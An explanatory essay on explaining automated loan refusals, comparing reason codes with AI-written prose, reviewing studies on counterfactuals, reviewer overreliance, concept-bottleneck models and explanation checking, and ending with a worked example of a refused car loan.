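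The second assumption is that the lender can compare changes in different factors using only the model's training data. To decide whether $5,000 more in income or six more months in a job is the smaller step, the lender needs a common scale. It could base one on how widely incomes and job lengths vary among past applicants, but that wouldn't show which step would be easier for this man. He might need the loan next week, or his employer might have already agreed to a raise.

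The third assumption is that following the advice affects only this decision. A woman who works longer hours to raise her income may lose a benefit for people with low incomes, and the lender has no reason to know about it. The fourth is that the model stays the same over time, has only yes-or-no outcomes, and is *monotonic*, meaning that moving a factor in the right direction never makes the outcome worse. If the lender retrains its model during the man's six-month wait, 60 points may no longer be enough.

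These assumptions matter less if the notice is only supposed to justify the refusal. Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons tend to identify an applicant's worst deficiencies, while counterfactuals identify the smallest change that would lead to approval. An applicant with a bankruptcy and slightly high card balances might get approved by paying down the cards. If the notice mentioned only the cards, it would give her good advice, but she wouldn't learn that the bankruptcy had counted heavily against her.

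The lender has to choose which of these she hears about. Barocas and colleagues see a risk of paternalism if the lender chooses what it thinks is best for her, and of self-dealing if it chooses what is best for itself. The lender could instead give her many alternatives, but with enough of them she or a competitor could reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

### How often could a named factor change the outcome?

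Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often computed reasons name something that could reverse a refusal by itself. For each factor, they calculated what share of the changes a person could make to it would lead to approval. One of their examples is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always be enough, so that factor scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

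They trained models on three public sets of credit data and used SHAP and LIME to pick the four most important factors in each refusal. The table shows how often none of the factors in an explanation could have reversed the decision on its own. The first column of figures shows how often no factor at all could have done so, which is the lowest rate any method could achieve.

| Data and model | No single factor would work | SHAP named none | LIME named none |
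|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity, logistic regression | 59% | 77% | 93% |
| FICO home equity, XGBoost | 75% | 82% | 93% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 28% | 47% | 66% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 24% | 43% | 42% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 32% | 99% | 100% |

On the FICO data with logistic regression, 41% of refused applicants could have been approved by changing one factor. SHAP identified such a factor for just over half of them. The German results are so poor partly because people could change only nine of the 36 inputs. Excluding unchangeable inputs from the start helped a lot on the German data, but on the FICO data it only reduced SHAP's failures from 77% to 70%.

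Some of the advice would also have been hard to guess from a code. One applicant was using 99% of his available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved him at 66% but not at 55%, and again below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, would have been approved only if that income were at least $581 lower. "Credit utilization" and "income" would be true reasons for these denials, but the second applicant would surely try to earn more. The problem here lies more in the model than in the notice. A lender can avoid such results by building a model that never penalizes a higher income.

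The study is a harsh test of a four-reason notice because it doesn't count cases where changing two of the named factors together would have reversed the refusal. On the FICO data with logistic regression, 37% of refused applicants needed at least two changes, and the notice may have named the right pair for some of them. Blattner and Spiess allowed all four inputs to change, but most of the applicants were still refused.

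Cheon and colleagues suggest naming only factors that could reverse the decision and giving no explanation to people whom no change would help. That would spare applicants some wasted effort, but a US lender could not do it because the law entitles every refused applicant to the actual reasons. It also would not be a good idea, because a reason that offers no recourse can still expose an error or illegal discrimination.

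### Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

A reviewer, by contrast, uses a reason to decide whether to let the decision stand. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on AI recommendations in other fields, and it gives little support to the idea that a fluent explanation helps her decide better.

The most relevant study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), is a field experiment run with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. In it, 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, used a standard set of criteria to pass or reject real entries to a health equity competition, 48 in all. Some screeners worked alone, and others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a written rationale. The rationale was a self-reported reason, and the researchers treated it as a plausible story rather than evidence of how the model worked.

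Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the consultancy Okoone, describes the latest version of the paper. It reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale. Those who worked alone, without knowing the AI's recommendation, agreed with it 54% of the time. The recommendation therefore changed many decisions, but an overseer tracking only overall agreement would have concluded that the rationale had no effect.

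Agreement can hide a large difference in accuracy. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two reviewers each follow 75 of them:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement | Correct decisions | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 65 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 75% | 75% | 13% |
| Second reviewer | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 65% | 20% |

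The last column shows what share of the answers a person accepts as correct are actually wrong, a measure from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

In the screening experiment, a panel of four experts supplied the right answers. A 2025 conference paper on it, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that AI recommendations led to better decisions than working alone, with or without a rationale, and that the rationale brought no further gain. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the later version's finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Screeners who read a rationale were especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject, including for entries that the panel wanted to keep.

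Wright also quotes the researchers' explanation that the prose works by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Their data on mouse clicks partly fit this. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more overruled it more often, particularly when they had a rationale to examine. Prose may therefore help people who are willing to check it, though the screeners who clicked most may already have had doubts.

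The experiment doesn't show how loan officers or caseworkers would behave. GPT-4 is an old model, the expert panel may have misjudged some entries, and nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded. The difference between the two kinds of criteria is probably the most useful result for an overseer. The rationale swayed people on matters of opinion, where they had little to check it against. In a credit file, "finances under strain" would therefore be riskier than "three late payments since March", even though both are prose.

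#### Short reasons against fluent ones

The screening experiment compared prose explanations with no explanation. No published experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more errors in the same decisions with reason codes or with free-form explanations. The closest evidence on credit is the FCA's finding that the method of explanation affected whether people could spot errors.

Short reasons can mislead people too. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and gave some of them brief explanations based on individual factors. They describe the effects on people's reliance as ambivalent. The problem isn't limited to laypeople. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and members of the public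 judged images of skin. The study found that explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

Some evidence also favours prose. *Tell Me a Story* used a language model to turn SHAP values into short narratives, and over 90% of a general audience found them convincing. Readers also summarized the AI's decisions more accurately than people who saw only the numbers. An applicant who has never heard of a Shapley value would surely prefer the narrative. But someone who can summarize a decision correctly may still not notice that it is wrong, and a reviewer who finds nearly every explanation convincing may not be checking them carefully.

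An explanation's content may matter more than its length. In the study of false trust, where participants had a stake in judging the answers correctly, explanations that gave only points in favor of the AI's answer produced a very high rate of false trust, while those that gave points for and against produced the lowest rate. A list of principal reasons is one-sided by design because it includes only what counted against the applicant. A reviewer who reads "short employment" and "many inquiries" doesn't see the applicant's ten years of on-time payments unless she opens the file.

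Whether a reviewer checks an AI's reason depends partly on how much effort it takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking an AI's explanation of a passage was as hard as reading the passage, and people just accepted the AI's answer. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. "Length of employment" is easy to check because the reviewer can look up one date. A paragraph about how six facts weigh against each other may take as long to check as the original application.

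The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers correct errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, people reviewing AI suggestions corrected fewer errors when they had to type in the right value than when they only had to flag the mistake. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and paying a bonus made no meaningful difference. Many agencies let a reviewer confirm a refusal with one click but require a written justification to overturn it. This probably lets more wrong refusals through, whether the reasons are fixed codes or free-form explanations.

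## How can codes and prose be combined?

A lender can give an overseer reason codes to count and an applicant a paragraph to read, provided both describe the same decision. The difficulty is keeping the language model that writes the paragraph from adding its own reasons. The lender can limit the factors used in the decision, so that it knows the possible reasons in advance. Or it can let the model reason freely and then require a structured record or check the text.

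### Rules decide and a language model writes

VERDICT, the clinical-trial system, uses a language model to prepare the conditions and a logic solver to make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* explains that the system marks a condition, such as "aged 18 or over", as observed if the patient's record settles it. If the record does not settle it, a written policy may supply a default value, and otherwise the condition stays unresolved. Along with its trace, the solver returns the *assumptions*, which are values that neither the record nor the policies established, and the *pivotal conditions*, which are a smallest set of changes that would reverse the answer.

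A language model puts these into sentences but can't change the decision. In one example, a 65-year-old man had symptoms of a blood clot in the lung after hip surgery. VERDICT found him eligible for a trial, although his age was the only entry requirement his record confirmed. The explanation made this clear and listed 12 items to confirm at his visit.

The trace must be faithful to the formal conditions because the solver used nothing else. The researchers prove that changing the pivotal conditions must reverse the decision, but the proof doesn't cover the original text. If the language model misreads a kidney test, the solver's inferences will still be valid, but they will be based on the wrong number.

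Leaving the decision to a solver did not reduce accuracy. On 363 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT running on GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best system that decided in prose. F1 penalizes both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. VERDICT disagreed with the official labels in 59 cases. In 31 of them, the record lacked some information and VERDICT filled the gap differently from the labelers. Only 10 of the disagreements came from mistranslating the text into conditions.

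The researchers also edited patients' records to remove the stated grounds for rejection, then ran each system again. VERDICT now accepted 84% of the patients, while the prose systems accepted between 27% and 65%. The difference is less certain than it looks, because a clinician who checked 15 of VERDICT's edited records found only seven valid. After the researchers adjusted for such errors, VERDICT's rate was 81% (confidence interval 56% to 95%) and the best prose system's was 73%.

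A lender with a scorecard is less likely to misread its inputs, since income and debts are already numbers in its files. The risk returns if a language model reads the payslips and bank statements. The model might count a gift from the applicant's parents as salary, and the resulting trace would still look flawless. The VERDICT paper warns that people may trust such traces too much for this reason.

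Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, tried a looser version without a solver. They trained language models to imitate simple decision rules, including a fictional decision tree for real US mortgage applications. The model first writes a short string such as "1,0,0,0,1", which records the result at each branch and the decision. It then uses that string to write the answer and the explanation separately. One explanation of an approval mentioned that the applicant was no older than 34, so an overseer could see that age was a factor and ask whether that was legal.

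On a simpler task, a weighted sum of eight numbers, Llama 3 8B's answers and explanations reached the same result 63% of the time without the string and 96.5% with it. For Phi-4, the figures were 47% and 99.5%. Because this agreement comes from training, it isn't guaranteed for the next applicant.

### Make the model decide through named concepts

Many decisions can't be reduced to rules that a solver can apply. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores the input on a list of concepts, such as "unstable employment" or "heavy debts", and then calculates its decision from those scores alone. If the calculation is a weighted sum, a lender can see which concepts contributed most, as it would on a scorecard. The concepts work like a list of reason codes that the model has to use to make the decision, instead of to explain it afterwards.

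The restriction usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, added concept layers to existing language models. F1 for detecting toxic comments fell from 0.716 to 0.708. The drop was larger when a model had to fill in a missing verb from its whole vocabulary. The right word was among its top five guesses 76% of the time, compared with 81% for a model without concepts.

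To test whether the toxicity model used its concepts, the researchers switched off the ones that contributed most to each correct detection. This lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 35 percentage points on average, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it by 0.3 points.

A language model named these concepts from examples after training, and Ranjbar and colleagues found some of the names too broad and a few misleading. A lender that printed such names as reason codes could be reporting a real influence under the wrong label. The bottleneck also makes only the last step of the decision easier to interpret, because the network that produces the concept scores is as hard to interpret as before.

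#### Thirty-three thousand concepts and an unnamed remainder

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built concepts into a model from the start. Their Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters and learned from text labelled with more than 33,000 named concepts. The score it gives each possible next word splits exactly into three parts:

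score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller versions, the penalty for adding concepts stayed roughly constant as the models grew.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores by size, but this includes concepts without names. For an overseer, the unnamed part is like a ticked "Other" box with no note. Suppose a score has a part of 2 from named concepts, 5 from unnamed concepts and 1 from everything else. Concepts then account for 7/8 of the score, or 87.5%, but only a quarter comes from concepts that a person could read.

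#### When a score carries more than its name

A concept bottleneck *leaks* when a concept score contains information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's figures still predict exactly how changing the score affects the output, so the only problem is the incomplete name.

Suppose a lender's model scores two applicants with identical work histories on "unstable employment". The applicant from a rich neighbourhood scores 0.71 and the one from a poor neighbourhood scores 0.79, and this difference leads the model to refuse only the second. The reason code for the refusal would be "Length of employment". An auditor would find that the employment date was correct, and that the model would approve the loan if she set the score to zero. Both checks would support the code, even though the applicants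 got different decisions because of their neighbourhoods.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before the final step. Both applicants would then count as unstable and get the same decision. But the neighbourhood could still push a borderline applicant's score from 0.48 to 0.52, which would change the rounded answer from no to yes.

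*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concept scores can leak information beyond the concepts themselves, so checking their accuracy isn't enough. It proposes comparing how well the outcome can be predicted from the model's scores and from the true values of the same concepts. If the model's scores predict it better, they must contain extra information.

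*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related test on image classifiers, replacing each model's concept scores with the true values. A model that uses its concepts as named should become more accurate, or at least no less accurate. Three of the models improved, but a fourth became much less accurate, which suggests that it had relied on something other than the concepts' meaning. Lenders can often run this test because they have the true values on file. For example, a lender could replace 0.71 and 0.79 with a single score calculated from the employment dates and see which decisions change.

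The labels used in training can also be wrong. A lender might use a language model to label thousands of old applications, but *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that such labels can include hallucinations, and that most methods that use these labels treat them as certain.

### Require a field for each part of the argument

A lender can also let the model reason freely but require a structured record of its reasoning. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record with separate fields for the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim, the tests, the objections, the missing information and the verdict. Under its main rule, an AI system may not store a memory, approve a plan or make any other lasting change without such a record.

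In a loan file, the field for objections would be especially useful because it would have to include the on-time payments that a list of principal reasons leaves out. The field for the kind of reasoning would separate two claims that are easy to confuse. "People with short employment default more often" describes a pattern in past loans, while "He would be a safer borrower after another year in this job" is a prediction about the effect of a change and needs different evidence.

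TRACE is so far only a proposal, and Chang and Chang leave a real evaluation to future work. They illustrate it with an imaginary flood rescue, in which a model predicts with confidence that a route will work even though its own warning scores show that the situation is unfamiliar. The record puts the plan on hold until after a drone inspection, and the system then approves a different route. Their planned benchmark would compare their eight-stage procedure with a model that fills in the whole record at once, and that model might work just as well.

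The rule guarantees that a record exists, but not that its contents are true. A model can invent an objection as fluently as a reason, and a full set of fields may look more convincing than a paragraph with the same errors. The record is more reliable if a separate program reads it and blocks the loan when the verdict is "on hold", because the record then affects the outcome. Somov and colleagues likewise found that models often ignored checklists unless a program calculated the decision from them. Even then, the model may have chosen "on hold" for reasons the record doesn't include.

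### Check the prose afterwards

If the explanation already exists as free text, an overseer can check it statement by statement. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, do this without needing a correct answer to compare it with:

1. They split the explanation into statements.
2. A language model judges whether earlier statements, alone or together, support each later one.
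3. A program follows these links backwards and accepts a statement only if everything it depends on leads back to the facts of the case.

A statement with no support is an *orphan*. If it has support that doesn't lead back to the facts, it is *unsupported*. In a loan letter, "your finances are under strain" would be an orphan unless the letter also mentioned the debts or missed payments behind it.

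The researchers tested the method on 40 real cases from children's urology. A small language model recommended the next step in each case and explained why, and two physicians labelled the 305 statements in its explanations. The researchers counted a statement as problematic if it was wrong, inconclusive or only partly true. They compared their method with simply asking a language model to judge each statement.

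| Checker | Sound statements accepted | Problematic statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, judging directly | 96% | 4% |
| Qwen3-30B, within the method | 59% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, judging directly | 82% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, within the method | 53% | 64% |

When asked directly, Qwen approved nearly everything. With the method, it caught about half of the problems but also rejected 41% of the sound statements. An overseer could use the method to decide which explanations to read first, though she would see many false alarms. The method did only slightly better than the best direct judge, and on olympiad mathematics three direct judges did better than its best version.

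Kohli and colleagues state that their method checks whether an explanation is coherent, not whether it is true. It also can't establish faithfulness. For the nurse whose file contained a clerk's remark, a paragraph about her high debts would pass because the debts are in the file and support the conclusion. The check would catch a reason with no basis in the file, but not a true fact that had no effect on the decision.

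### One refused loan as a full record

Codes and prose can be used together. Suppose the man who applied for a car loan scores 125 on the lender's scorecard, where the pass mark is 200. The lender compares him with people who just pass and reports every item on which he scores at least 15 points lower than they do.

| Item | Value in his file | His points | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall |
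|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of car | 14 years | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Length of employment | 8 months | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Debt payments | 46% of income | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Inquiries | 5 since June | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Payment history | No late payments in 10 years | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Total | | 125 | 205 | 80 |

The lender's code list has no entry for the age of the car. The software therefore selects "Other" and won't save the record until the line next to it names something in the file. It can copy the name and value of the scorecard item, so nobody has to make up a description. The record then contains:

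- **Decision:** refused with 125 points, under a stated version of the scorecard and reference group.
- **Reason 1:** Other, "age of car: 14 years", from the registration document.
- **Reason 2:** "Length of employment", 8 months, from the employer's letter.
- **Reason 3:** "Excessive obligations in relation to income", 46%, from the credit report and payslips.
- **In his favour:** payment history, 10 points above the average.
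- **Effect of changes:** matching the averages on all three reasons would bring him to 205 points. Matching any two would not be enough.

The applicant's credit inquiries are not among the three reasons because he fell only 10 points short on them. A language model receives the reasons and writes: "We refused this loan mainly because the car is 14 years old. You have also been in your job for only eight months, and your debt payments take up 46% of your income."

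#### Checking that the paragraph adds nothing

Before the letter goes out, software compares the paragraph with the record:

1. The model that writes the paragraph has to tag each clause with the number of a reason.
2. A program rejects the draft if a clause has no tag, a reason has no clause, or a figure differs from the record.
3. A second language model sees the clauses without their tags and matches each one to a reason or to "none of these". The program rejects the draft if the two sets of answers differ.
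4. After two failed drafts, the lender sends a fixed sentence for each code instead.

Suppose a draft adds, "Your five recent applications suggest that your finances are under strain." This check should reject the draft because inquiries are not among the three reasons and nothing in the record matches "under strain." A check against the file alone might accept it because the number of applications is correct.

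A clause such as "you have been in your job for only eight months, so your income is unreliable" is harder to catch. The second model may match the whole clause to length of employment and miss the added claim about his income. Fixed sentences avoid this risk. They may also lose less content, since templates did better than fluent rewriting in Hong and Roth's experiment.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination on real refusals. Matching a clause to one of three reasons should be easier than judging medical reasoning, but the urology results are a good reason to measure how accurate it is. A lender could insert false reasons into a few hundred paragraphs, then count how many the check catches and how many correct paragraphs it rejects.

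#### When to add a code

A lender that computes its reasons can find many gaps in its list of codes before it refuses anyone, by checking that every input to the scorecard or model has a suitable code. This check would have shown at the start that the age of the car had none.

Other gaps appear only in use, particularly when loan officers make the decisions. The CFPB advises lenders to add reasons that come up often, without saying how often, so a lender needs a rule of its own. One option is to review the list whenever "Other" rises by more than chance would explain. For n refusals a month and a usual share p, the limit could be

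np + 3√[np(1 − p)]

If the lender issues 2,000 refusals and usually codes 5% of them as "Other", it expects 100 uses of "Other" and reviews its list of codes if there are more than 129. Someone then reads the notes and groups those that mean the same thing. Any reason behind at least 1% of refusals gets its own code, starting with the most common. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds concept lists for AI models in a similar way, with each round adding the concept that best explains the model's current failures. This produced a shorter list than other methods did, with accuracy close to that of an unrestricted model.

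The lender should also apply the 1% rule to each group of applicants separately. A rule applied only to the total could easily miss a reason that mostly affects one group, as immigration status did in the mortgage records.

The lender can also learn from how the counts shift after it revises the list. If it adds "age of car", use of "Other" should fall by about as much as use of the new code rises. If "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" falls instead, officers had probably been ticking it as the nearest code. To keep the counts comparable over time, the lender has to date each version of the list and re-sort the old notes under the new codes. It can't re-sort an "Other" that has no note.

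#### What the record leaves out

The record shows where each value came from, but not whether it is correct. If the registration document gives the wrong year for the car, the codes and the paragraph will both use the wrong age, and the check won't catch the error. The man can correct it, because the letter gives the car's age as 14 years.

He can't tell whether the age of the car is a proxy for something else. People in poor neighbourhoods probably drive older cars on average, so this item may lower their scores even if the lender never looks at an address. An auditor couldn't detect this from one man's file, and would have to compare many applicants and test whether those with older cars default more often than otherwise similar people with newer ones.

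The record also starts only when the application reaches the scorecard. If a salesman had steered the man towards a loan with a higher pass mark, or discouraged his neighbour from applying, there would be no reason code for either.
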